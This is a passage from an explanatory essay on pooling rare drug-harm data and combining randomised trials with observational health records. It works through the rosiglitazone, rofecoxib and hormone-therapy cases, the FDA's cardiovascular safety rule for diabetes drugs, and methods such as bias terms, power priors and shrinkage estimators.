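In trial A, 5.25 of the 7 cases would be expected in the drug group by chance, and 6 occurred there. In trial B, 12.5 would be expected in the drug group, and 20 occurred. The total excess is 8.25 and the total variance is about 10.7, so Peto's method gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. That is a little too high, because the method becomes biased when the groups differ greatly in size. According to *Bayesian Meta-Analyses Could Be More* (2026), the method works well enough if no more than about 1% of patients have the event and the groups are of similar size.

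Exact methods take the number of cases in each trial as given and calculate the probability of every possible split between the two groups. Bayesian methods add a prior distribution, which strongly affects the result when cases are few, as with the contrast agent. Both can handle zero counts without altering the data. *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (2026) uses another method to combine five studies of steroids and stomach or bowel bleeding, most of which had a group with no cases, without adding anything to the data.

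Researchers disagree about whether to include trials with no cases in either group. Such a trial adds nothing to either sum in Peto's method. It doesn't show whether the drug doubles or halves the risk, but it does suggest that the risk is low with or without the drug. It therefore belongs in an estimate of how many extra people per 1,000 the drug will harm, because that estimate uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. Some models include these trials by treating the risks in all the groups as draws from common distributions. The standard version ignores which groups came from the same trial, and *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026) tries to correct this flaw.

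### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, is a diabetes drug of the thiazolidinedione class. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show its effect on heart attacks, which are common in people with diabetes.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials covering about 27,800 patients. There were 86 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone groups and 72 in the smaller control groups. Peto's method gave an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74).

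Rücker and Schumacher show that adding up the raw totals across trials gives an odds ratio of 0.94, which would have hidden the increase. This happens because the treatment and control groups differed in size. Many short trials with few heart attacks had several rosiglitazone groups, which Nissen and Wolski merged into one large group per trial. One big trial with many heart attacks had about twice as many control patients as rosiglitazone patients.

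The result also depended on how a few heart attacks were classified. The published interval implies a total variance of about 36 in Peto's formula, and therefore about 13 more heart attacks on rosiglitazone than expected. An excess below about 11.8 would not have been statistically significant, so reclassifying about three of the 86 heart attacks as something else would have made the finding inconclusive. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in classification could affect the odds ratios, and in most of the trials no central committee had checked the diagnoses.

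Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, tested how much the result depended on the statistical method. The usual formulas with the 0.5 correction gave no statistically significant effect. Exact methods, Bayesian methods and better corrections gave odds ratios close to Peto's. When they kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups, the evidence for an increase in heart attacks was stronger (p = 0.01). When they instead used risk differences and added 12 trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

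These results disagree less than they seem to. Almost all the estimates pointed towards harm, and p-values of 0.03 and 0.06 are similar evidence, even though only the first counts as significant. The 0.5 correction is also a poor choice for trials with such unequal groups.

None of these formulas corrects for uneven dropout. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials. In two-thirds of them, a larger share of patients left early from the control group than from the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stop counting heart attacks when patients leave, the control group is followed for less time, and rosiglitazone looks worse than it is. Counting events per person-year would correct for the shorter follow-up, but not for differences between the patients who left and those who stayed.

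RECORD, a large trial that the European regulator asked for in 2000, did not settle the question. It assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone or standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports the final results. The rate of cardiovascular hospitalisation or death was almost the same in both groups, but the ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. The heart attack result is consistent with both no increase and the 43% increase reported in 2007.

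Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained the records of individual patients from 33 of GSK's trials, which had 21,156 participants. They found a clear increase in heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09), and a smaller, uncertain increase in heart attacks. The estimates for heart attacks now include:

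| Analysis | Trials | Odds ratio for heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals, Rücker and Schumacher | 42 | 0.94 (0.69–1.29) |
| Peto's method, Nissen and Wolski | 42 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| The same trials plus early RECORD results, Friedrich and colleagues | 43 | 1.35 (1.04–1.75) |
| Patient-level data, random effects, Wallach and colleagues | 30 | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Patient-level data plus summaries of other trials, Wallach and colleagues | 60 | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |
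| The same, with trials that had no heart attacks, Wallach and colleagues | 136 | 1.08 (0.89–1.31) |

Wallach and colleagues' main figures use the 0.5 correction. Their estimates rose with the treatment-arm correction, so 1.17 and 1.09 may be somewhat low. Rosiglitazone probably causes heart failure. It may also cause a modest number of heart attacks, but more than a hundred trials have not shown this conclusively.

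Regulators had to act before the evidence was clear, and they reached different decisions. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted its use, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after an independent team re-examined RECORD and confirmed its findings. Critics still object to how GSK designed and ran that trial.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. But according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, patients on rofecoxib had 2.37 times the risk of cardiovascular events (1.39 to 4.06) as those on naproxen.

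*Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that VIGOR's investigators suggested naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But to explain the whole difference between the groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 58% of cardiovascular events (1 − 1/2.37), a very large effect for a painkiller.

APPROVe, a trial in people with a history of bowel polyps, compared rofecoxib with a placebo. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 1.5 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, a difference of about one extra event for every 139 people treated for a year. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

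In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) examined whether researchers could have seen the risk sooner. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result as each new trial is added. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was already 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). They also estimated from non-randomised studies that naproxen lowers the risk of heart attack by about 14%. If naproxen lowered the risk of cardiovascular events in VIGOR by the same proportion, accounting for this would reduce the relative risk only from 2.37 to about 2.0.

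The end of 2000 may be too early a date, because a cumulative meta-analysis tests the data repeatedly and VIGOR supplied many of the heart attacks. In *Pooled analysis of rofecoxib placebo-controlled clinical trial data*, Ross, Madigan and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen question by combining patient-level data from 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials. Using only the data available at each date, they found a borderline 35% increase in the risk of cardiovascular events or death by June 2001 (1.00 to 1.96). By April 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, the increase was 39% and no longer borderline (1.07 to 1.80).

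Health records supported the trials. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) studied about 1.4 million users of painkillers in the Kaiser Permanente health plan in California, among whom there were 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.59 times the risk of patients on celecoxib, a similar drug (1.10 to 2.32). At doses above the standard 25 mg a day, they had 3.58 times the risk. The agreement is persuasive because the placebo-controlled trials should be free of the confounding that affects the health-plan study.

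Health records alone might not have given an earlier warning. In UK records, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a statistically significant increase only after the drug had been on sale for three years. At two years, the estimate was almost the same (1.48, versus 1.46 at three years), but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

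Records did show who was using such drugs. In Western Australia in 2000, 69% of older patients who took arthritis medicines also took medicines for cardiovascular disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. Rofecoxib's trials had largely excluded patients like these. Even if the relative risk was the same for them, the drug would have caused more extra heart attacks per 1,000 users than among trial participants, because their background rate was higher.

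### Results that stayed with the companies

In both cases, the manufacturer could have done the decisive analysis years before outsiders did. Of the 35 trials that Nissen and Wolski took from GSK's online registry, 26 had never appeared in a journal. The registry gave only totals, so Nissen and Wolski could not tell when a heart attack happened or whether the patient who had it later died. They called on GSK to give the full data to an independent academic centre.

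Wallach and colleagues obtained patient-level data and compared them with the earlier summaries for 29 trials. In 26 of these, the patient-level data contained more heart attacks. But not all the missing cases were evidence of harm, because some were in control groups. Where both kinds of data existed, they gave broadly similar odds ratios, which outsiders could not have known without the records.

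With rofecoxib, the missing information delayed a clearer warning. Merck did not publish the data behind the drug's approval until about a year and a half after the approval, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. A 2002 analysis, which relied partly on unpublished data from FDA reports, showed a significant increase in serious cardiovascular events in VIGOR. Only Merck could have pooled all its placebo-controlled trials as they finished, and AI developers have similar control over their logs.

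### The 1.8 and 1.3 rule

After the rosiglitazone dispute, the FDA stopped relying on the heart attacks that happened to occur in diabetes trials. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), it told companies to include older and sicker patients and to have an independent committee check every cardiovascular event without knowing which drug the patient took. Companies could pool their trials if they preserved the randomised comparison within each one.

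The guidance also set two limits on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. Before approval, this upper bound had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. This let the FDA approve a promising drug while some uncertainty remained, but only if the company kept collecting evidence. The FDA also said that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

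The number of events a company needs follows from the width of the interval. With two equal groups and d events in total, about d/2 occur in each group if the drug has no effect. The variance of the log ratio is then about 2/d + 2/d = 4/d, and its standard error is 2/√d. Suppose a company wants a 90% chance that the upper bound for a harmless drug will fall below a limit M. It needs

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln M)² ≈ 42.04 / (ln M)²

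Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 1.282 from the 90% chance of success. For M = 1.8, ln M is 0.588 and d is 122. For M = 1.3, ln M is 0.262 and d is 611. The limit of 1.3 requires five times as many events because the interval must be less than half as wide, and the number of events needed is inversely proportional to the square of the width. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require about 30,500 patient-years, or about 10,000 patients followed for three years.

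Earlier drug programmes had far fewer events. A background paper by the FDA (2018) lists 40, 38 and 18 events for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin. With 40 events in equal groups, the upper bound would be about 1.86 even if the observed ratio were 1. The later trials of these three drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events.

By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials. None showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some showed a reduction. Novo Nordisk designed SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of semaglutide, to collect at least 122 events and rule out a ratio of 1.8. The events occurred in 6.6% of patients on semaglutide and 8.9% on placebo, a ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95), according to Wiki Journal Club's *SUSTAIN 6*.

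The trials also found possible harms that the rule did not target. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. The FDA could not tell whether similar drugs lacked these harms or whether their trials were too short or too different to show them.

A harmful drug could still pass the rule. With 611 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 10% would have about an even chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a 10% increase could affect many patients.

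The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (March 2020) withdrew the rule and proposed a replacement, which the agency still listed as a draft in May 2026. None of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes, and the FDA's advisers wanted it to require further trials in response to specific signals rather than for every drug. Under the draft, late-stage trials should include at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. It also sets minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease.

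The new minimum provides less certainty about heart risk than the old rule did. At an event rate of 2% a year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 80 events, or 160 with an equally large control group. Those 160 events would be enough for the 1.8 limit but only about a quarter of the number needed for the 1.3 limit.

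## Combining randomised and observational data in one estimate

Randomised trials give unbiased estimates, but even all the trials of a drug pooled together may include too few cases to rule out a serious harm. Health records contain far more cases, so their estimates are more precise, but they may be biased because doctors and patients chose who took the drug. Methods for combining the two sources differ mainly in how much weight they give the records.

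Suppose a trial finds a log risk ratio of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.5, and health records give 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. As ordinary risk ratios, these are 2.0 (95% interval 0.76 to 5.4) and 1.35 (1.11 to 1.64). Naive pooling treats the records as if they were another trial and weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance. The trial gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4 and the records get 1/0.1² = 100:

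(4 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3) / 104 ≈ 0.32

The pooled standard error is 1/√104, or about 0.098, so the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.51. The records supply 96% of the weight, so nearly all of their bias passes into the result. Their standard error of 0.1 measures only chance, so the interval doesn't account for that bias and is weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

### Adding a term for bias

The most direct remedy is to treat the records' estimate as the sum of the true effect, a bias and a chance error. Before looking at the results, analysts choose a plausible distribution for the bias, with mean b and standard deviation s. As in empirical calibration, they subtract b from the records' estimate and add s² to its variance, so that

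weight of the records = 1 / (SE² + s²)

*Network meta-analysis incorporating randomized controlled trials and non-randomized comparative cohort studies* describes two adjustments to the estimate from observational records. Increasing its variance gives the records less weight, and shifting its mean corrects for a suspected over- or underestimate.

Suppose analysts have no reason to expect bias in either direction and choose b = 0 and s = 0.3. They are then 95% confident that bias changes the risk ratio by less than a factor of 1.8. The records' weight falls from 100 to 10, and the pooled estimate becomes 0.41, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.94, so the analysts can no longer rule out that the drug is harmless.

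The table repeats the calculation for other values of s. The last column assumes unlimited records, whose estimate is still 0.3 but has no chance error.

| Standard deviation of the bias (s) | Pooled log risk ratio (95% interval) | The same with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive pooling) | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.51) | 0.30 (no width) |
| 0.1 | 0.33 (0.06 to 0.60) | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.51) |
| 0.2 | 0.37 (−0.03 to 0.77) | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) |
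| 0.3 | 0.41 (−0.11 to 0.94) | 0.41 (−0.10 to 0.91) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (−0.20 to 1.20) | 0.50 (−0.19 to 1.19) |

Once s is 0.2 or more, additional records barely narrow the interval. With s = 0.3, the records' weight cannot exceed 1/0.09, or about 11, which is the weight of a trial 2.8 times as large as this one. This limit holds however many patients the records cover, and it would also apply to millions of chatbot conversations. Unlimited records would narrow the interval only from 0.52 on each side to 0.50, while a trial four times as large would narrow it to 0.38.

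The conclusion therefore depends heavily on b and s. In this example, the interval excludes zero only if s is below about 0.16. But if analysts think the records make the drug look safer than it is and set b = −0.2, keeping s at 0.3, the pooled estimate rises to 0.56 (0.03 to 1.08), which is again statistically significant.

Analysts cannot estimate the bias in the records' main result from that result alone. They can estimate b and s from negative controls, or from earlier studies that compared records with trials, if they expect the new drug's bias to be similar.

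### Discounting the records by a fixed share

A power prior reduces the influence of the records in another way. Analysts raise the records' likelihood (the probability of the data for each possible effect θ) to a power η between 0 and 1, and use the result as the prior for analysing the trial:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | records)^η × π₀(θ)

Here π₀, the prior before anyone has seen the records, is usually vague. Setting the power η to 0 discards the records, and setting it to 1 gives naive pooling. For a normally distributed estimate, η multiplies the records' weight. In the example, η = 0.1 reduces that weight from 100 to 10, which gives the same answer as a bias term with s = 0.3.

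The two methods give increasingly different intervals as the number of records grows. With 100 times as many records, their standard error falls to 0.01 and their weight rises to 10,000. A power of 0.1 reduces that weight to 1,000, compared with 4 for the trial, and the interval narrows to between 0.24 and 0.36. With the bias term, the interval still runs from about −0.10 to 0.91. Using a fixed power implies that bias shrinks as the dataset grows, but bias from confounding does not.

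Analysts also need to choose η. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, note that it is hard to set by expert opinion. They prefer the value that makes the combined model best predict the trial patients' outcomes. They tested this in simulations with 300 people in the trial and 1,200 in the records. With no hidden confounding, the method shortened the interval by almost 45%. But at some levels of confounding, fewer than 60% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect.

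### Hierarchical models

Cross-design synthesis combines many studies of different designs, often with a three-level hierarchical model. Each study's true effect varies around the mean for its design, and the means for trials and for observational studies vary around an overall mean:

- study's estimate = study's true effect + chance error
- study's true effect = mean for its design + variation between studies
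- mean for a design = overall mean + variation between designs, with standard deviation ω

*The importance of adjusting for potential confounders in Bayesian hierarchical models* applies a three-level Bayesian hierarchical model to 4 randomised and 40 non-randomised studies of treatments for abdominal aneurysms. Analysed separately, the trials gave an odds ratio of 0.32 (0.13 to 0.76) and the other studies gave 0.57 (0.41 to 0.82). In the hierarchical model, the trials' estimate rose to 0.43, while the estimate from the more numerous non-randomised studies fell only to 0.54. The overall estimate was 0.49 (0.21 to 0.98).

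In the worked example, each design has only one study, so the model doesn't need its middle level. With ω = 0.3, the overall estimate is 0.39 (−0.15 to 0.94), and the estimate for the trial falls from 0.70 to 0.47.

The model assumes that trials are as likely as records to deviate from the overall mean, which is hard to justify if randomisation is meant to remove confounding. The overall mean averages over study designs, so it may not be the effect in any real group of patients. With only two designs, the data contain very little information about ω, so the combined estimate depends on the prior for ω. McCarron, Pullenayegum and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models Combining Different Study Types and Adjusting for Covariate Imbalances*, also warn that differences between treated and untreated patients in non-randomised studies can bias the combined estimate.

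### Letting the disagreement decide

Instead of choosing the amount of bias in advance, analysts can look at how much the two sources disagree. In test-then-pool, they test whether the two estimates differ and pool them only if the difference is not statistically significant:

z = (0.7 − 0.3) / √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.78

The test statistic is well below 1.96, so analysts would pool the estimates naively and report 0.32. But with a trial this small, the test would detect a bias of 0.3 in the records only about 9% of the time. The method is least able to reject biased records when the trial is small, which is when analysts most want to use the records.

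Lin and colleagues also review a more gradual method. If d is the observed difference between the estimates, the records' share of the average is

λ = V(trial) / [d² + V(trial) + V(records)]

where V is the variance. Here λ = 0.25 / (0.16 + 0.26), or about 0.60, and the pooled estimate is 0.46. A larger disagreement would reduce the records' share. The formula assumes that d is a fair guide to the bias, but d also contains the trial's large chance error. At worst, the average squared error is 2.25 times that of the trial alone.

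In simulations by Lin and colleagues, most such methods reduced the typical error when the bias in the records was less than about twice the trial's standard error. When the bias was between about two and five standard errors, they often did worse than the trial alone, because the bias was large enough to matter but too small for the methods to detect reliably. When the bias was larger still, most methods gave the records almost no weight.

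An estimate can have a lower typical error and still have an untrustworthy interval. Suppose the records in the worked example have a true bias of exactly 0.3. Naive pooling then has a typical error of about 0.30, lower than the trial's 0.5, but only about 16% of its 95% intervals would contain the true effect.

Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, proved that researchers can improve the estimate without knowing how large the bias in the observational data is. But no method can produce intervals that are valid at every level of bias and also keep narrowing as records accumulate. Researchers can get much shorter intervals only if they already know that the bias is small.

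Even the improved estimate has a drawback. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) proves that if a method's error stays within a fixed multiple of the trial's, however biased the records are, the method cannot improve on the trial by more than a constant factor, even when the records are unbiased. Chen and colleagues' estimator can gain more because it allows a somewhat larger error in bad cases. Lin and colleagues advise against using this estimator because some bias remains however much the two sources disagree.

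### Shrinking many estimates at once

Shrinkage estimators need several effects instead of one, such as the drug's effect in different age groups. They pull each of the trial's estimates towards the matching estimate from the records. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, give a formula that, when all the groups matter equally, becomes

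combined estimate = trial − λ × (trial − records)

λ = (sum of the trial's variances) / (sum of the squared differences between trial and records)

Suppose we divide the example into four equal age groups. Each group has a quarter of the trial's data, so its standard error is about 1 and the four variances add up to 4. If the squared differences add up to 5.74, λ is about 0.70:

| Age group | Trial | Records | Combined |
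|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 60–69 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 70–79 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 80 and over | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Rosenman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the combined estimates have a lower expected total error than the trial's, however biased the records are. There must be at least four groups if all have the same standard error, and the true effect in each group must be the same in the trial and the records. The trial's estimates must also be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for a rare harm because some age groups may have no cases.

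The guarantee covers the total error across the groups, so the estimate for a single group, or for the average effect, can still get worse. In one set of simulations in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026), with a sample of 300, a shrinkage method had a typical error of 0.281 for the average effect, compared with 0.255 for the trial alone. Naive pooling had an error of 0.835, almost all of it from bias. The paper's own method had an error of 0.177, but with a sample of 3,000 it was barely better than the trial alone (0.055 against 0.056).

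*Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) proposes designing the trial to complement a completed observational study, so that shrinkage estimates combining the two are more precise.

### Using a trial to correct the records

Another approach is to use the trial to measure the records' bias, then subtract it. For the average effect in one population, this adds nothing to the trial's result. In the worked example, the records seem too low by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 compared with the trial, and adding 0.4 to their estimate gives the trial's 0.7 again. Lin and colleagues found the same in simulations, where two correction methods did not reduce the error in the average effect.

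Correction is more useful for patients whom the trial left out. A method by Kallus and colleagues, which Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, starts by estimating the effect for each type of patient x from the records. It then fits a simple function to the gap between the trial and the records, usually a straight line:

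corrected effect(x) = records' effect(x) + β × x

Suppose the trial's estimate of extra cases per 1,000 people is higher than the records' estimate by 1 at age 55 and by 2 at age 65. A straight line through these two gaps predicts a gap of 3 at age 75, where the trial had no patients. If the records show 4 extra cases per 1,000 at that age, the corrected estimate is 7.

The correction is accurate only if the bias follows the straight line. Confounding might rise sharply after 70, when doctors begin to avoid the drug in frail patients, and the trial would contain no sign of it. A trial can reveal bias in the records, but Fawkes and colleagues prove that it cannot rule out large bias, even among the kinds of patients it included, unless researchers assume that the bias changes smoothly. Without that assumption, the bias could be large in a group so narrow that the trial included almost nobody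 from it.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy for women after menopause is the best-known case in which records and a large trial gave conflicting results. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease (0.53 to 0.84). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that assigned 16,608 women to this combination or a placebo, found that women given the combination had 1.29 times the risk of those given the placebo (1.02 to 1.63).

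Naive pooling of these two results gives a risk ratio of 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08), which would have hidden the harm. Adding a bias term with s = 0.3 gives 1.19 (0.95 to 1.48), which is closer to the trial but still inconclusive. The log risk ratios differ by 0.67, more than twice the assumed standard deviation, so s = 0.3 was too small. Test-then-pool would have worked well here, because the difference has a z-value of about 4 and analysts would have kept the two sources separate.

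The Women's Health Initiative also followed 53,054 women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones, so researchers could examine why the studies disagreed. According to *Comparing the Observational and Clinical Trial Arms of the Women's Health Initiative*, the relative risks of heart disease, stroke and blood clots among these women were 39% to 48% lower than in the trial after adjustment for age. Adjusting for diet, exercise and other risk factors reduced the gap to between 30% and 38%. When researchers also accounted for how long each woman had been taking hormones, the results were in "fairly close" agreement.

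Time since starting treatment matters because the added risk of heart disease is highest soon after women start. Suppose a drug doubles the risk in the first year and has no effect afterwards. A five-year trial of new users will give an average risk ratio of about (2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.2. A cohort study of women who have taken the drug for several years will give a ratio of 1, because it misses the first year, and women who had heart attacks in that year may have stopped the drug or died before the study began.

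Target trial emulation avoids this mistake. Researchers describe the trial they would ideally run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and how they would analyse the results. They then imitate each part as closely as the records allow. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues did this with the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They compared women who started hormones with women who did not, followed both groups from that point, and kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped taking them.

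This explained much of the gap. As in the trial, the risk of heart disease appeared to be higher soon after women started hormones. Differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could account for much of the rest. Prentice (2008) likewise reports in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* that trials and cohort studies agree on an early rise in heart disease and a later rise in breast cancer.

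Researchers still disagree about what the cohort studies got wrong. In *The potential role of estrogen in the prevention of heart disease*, Rossouw argued that systematic biases made hormones look more beneficial and less risky than they were. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* argues that trials have since confirmed the cohort results for women who are under 60 and within ten years of menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, reports that most women in the Women's Health Initiative trial started hormones much later. It treats the benefit of an early start as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from later subgroup analyses.

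If the hypothesis is right, the two kinds of study disagreed partly because they measured different effects in different women, and not only because of bias. No single pooled number would then have been correct for both.

### How often records agree with trials

The mistake in the hormone studies is common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022 had at least one bias that came from the study's design. One example is immortal time bias. If researchers count patients as users from the day of diagnosis but some start the drug a year later, those patients must have survived that year, which makes the drug look protective.

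Emulation can prevent these errors, but it cannot remove confounding by unrecorded traits. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between the results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely matched the trial's design.

In 79% of the pairs, the difference between the two results was within the range expected from chance. If chance were the only cause of disagreement, that figure would be about 95%. On average, the emulations' risk ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. The emulations' ratios were 24% lower than the trials' for blood clots and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes.

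Comparisons like these could help analysts choose b and s for a new study. But Wang and colleagues mostly used each trial's main outcome, which is often the drug's intended benefit. Doctors prescribe a drug because they expect that benefit, and they rarely foresee an unknown harm, so confounding may affect estimates of the benefit and the harm differently.

TrialProbe deals directly with harms. To build it, Steinberg, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2023) extracted side effects from a public registry of 33,701 trials (*Using public clinical trial reports to probe non-experimental causal inference methods*). They kept randomised, blinded trials that compared one drug with another, which gave them 12,967 comparisons, such as nausea on drug A versus drug B. Because most drugs differ little in most side effects, they shrank each odds ratio towards 1, with more shrinkage when there were few cases.

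Steinberg and colleagues then made the same comparisons in a database of insurance claims from more than 88 million Americans, using three methods. One made no adjustment for differences between patients. The other two used propensity scores, one to match similar patients and the other to weight them. The team checked only whether a statistically significant result in the claims was in the same direction as the trial result.

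For side effects with an odds ratio of at least 2 in the trials, the two adjusted methods gave the right direction at least 80% of the time. But only 29% of the results from matching and 22% of those from weighting were significant. The unadjusted method gave significant results 72% of the time but was wrong more often.

Agreement was poor for weaker effects. Among all 293 comparisons that were statistically significant in the trials, when the adjusted methods also found a significant effect, its direction matched the trial's only 58% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steinberg and colleagues think many of these trial results were false alarms, since testing thousands of side effects produces some significant results by chance. The claims data also have gaps. For example, they record nicotine use poorly, so comparisons between nicotine and bupropion, an antidepressant also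 used to stop smoking, were unreliable with every method.

TrialProbe therefore supports using claims data to detect large differences between drugs. It gives much less support for using the data to estimate the size of a modest risk, which a pooled analysis usually needs to do.

### A procedure for safety decisions

Some statisticians propose that researchers should pool only after the records have passed a test against a trial. Their procedure for safety decisions after a drug goes on sale has three stages:

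1. **Feasibility.** Researchers emulate an existing trial in the records, match the patients to those in the trial and compare the results. If the results differ and there is no medical explanation, they stop and run a new randomised study.
2. **Integration.** If the results agree, researchers either pool the two sources or use the same study design for patients whom the trial excluded.
3. **Sensitivity analysis.** Researchers change the doubtful choices and check whether the conclusion changes. Medicare claims, for instance, record deaths but not their causes, so researchers might count all deaths as cardiovascular and then repeat the analysis without them.

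The proposal's main example is the FDA's old rule for diabetes drugs. A company might have enough cardiovascular events before approval to meet the 1.8 limit, and then use matched records instead of another large trial to meet the 1.3 limit.

The bias term limits how much weight those records can add. Suppose a company's trials have 122 events across two groups of equal size, and both the trials and the records give a risk ratio of exactly 1. The trials have a weight of 122/4 = 30.5, and an upper bound of 1.3 requires a total weight of about 56. Even unlimited records can supply the rest only if s is below about 0.2.

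The first stage can't guarantee this. With 122 events, the trials' standard error is about 0.18, so this check would usually miss a bias of 0.2. It will catch badly biased records, but researchers still need other evidence, such as negative controls, that the remaining bias is small.

### Whether to pool at all

Supporters of pooling point out that regulators have to combine the evidence in some way. *Evidence Synthesis in Harm Assessment of Medicines* notes that critics object to regulators relying on intuitive expert judgement, and cites rosiglitazone as an example of a drug with conflicting evidence. With a formula, analysts must state how much bias they expect, and others can change that number and see how the estimate changes. Prentice, Langer and colleagues, in *Combined analysis of women's health initiative observational and clinical trial data*, add that analysing both sources together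 can reveal biases and extend a trial's findings.

Opponents reply that the formula makes a guess look like a measurement. In the worked example, the evidence for harm is significant when s is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2, and the data cannot show which value is right. Ordinary meta-analysis also weights studies by precision, regardless of how relevant their patients are. If the drug's effect differs between trial patients and ordinary patients, the pooled figure may describe neither group.

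Some opponents would rather present the two results side by side, as regulators have done. In January 2019 an FDA advisory meeting considered sotagliflozin for type 1 diabetes. Trials had shown an increased risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. Sentinel data showed higher rates in off-label use than reviewers expected from the trials. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference, which was a reason for concern.

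*Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) finds that adding more databases can dilute the bias if there are many of them and their biases average out to zero, but not if they share a bias. Insurance databases from several companies may all have the same bias, because doctors everywhere tend to keep certain drugs for sicker patients.

A single pooled interval can be badly misleading, as opponents of pooling argue, but their objection is weaker when analysts pool over a range of plausible biases. Analysts can report the trial, the records and a table of pooled results for several values of the bias parameter s. Evidence of harm is strong if it holds at every plausible value. If it depends on one value, regulators still need to find out whether that value is right.

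Researchers can also use records without losing the benefit of randomisation. In prognostic adjustment, they use old records to predict each trial patient's outcome without the new drug, then adjust the trial's results for these predictions. The adjusted results still compare groups formed by chance. The European Medicines Agency has endorsed one version, called PROCOVA. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, prognostic adjustment shortened the intervals by about 12%, and they stayed reliable despite hidden confounding in the records. In other simulations it gave no benefit. It will probably help little with rare harms, because records seldom predict who will suffer them.

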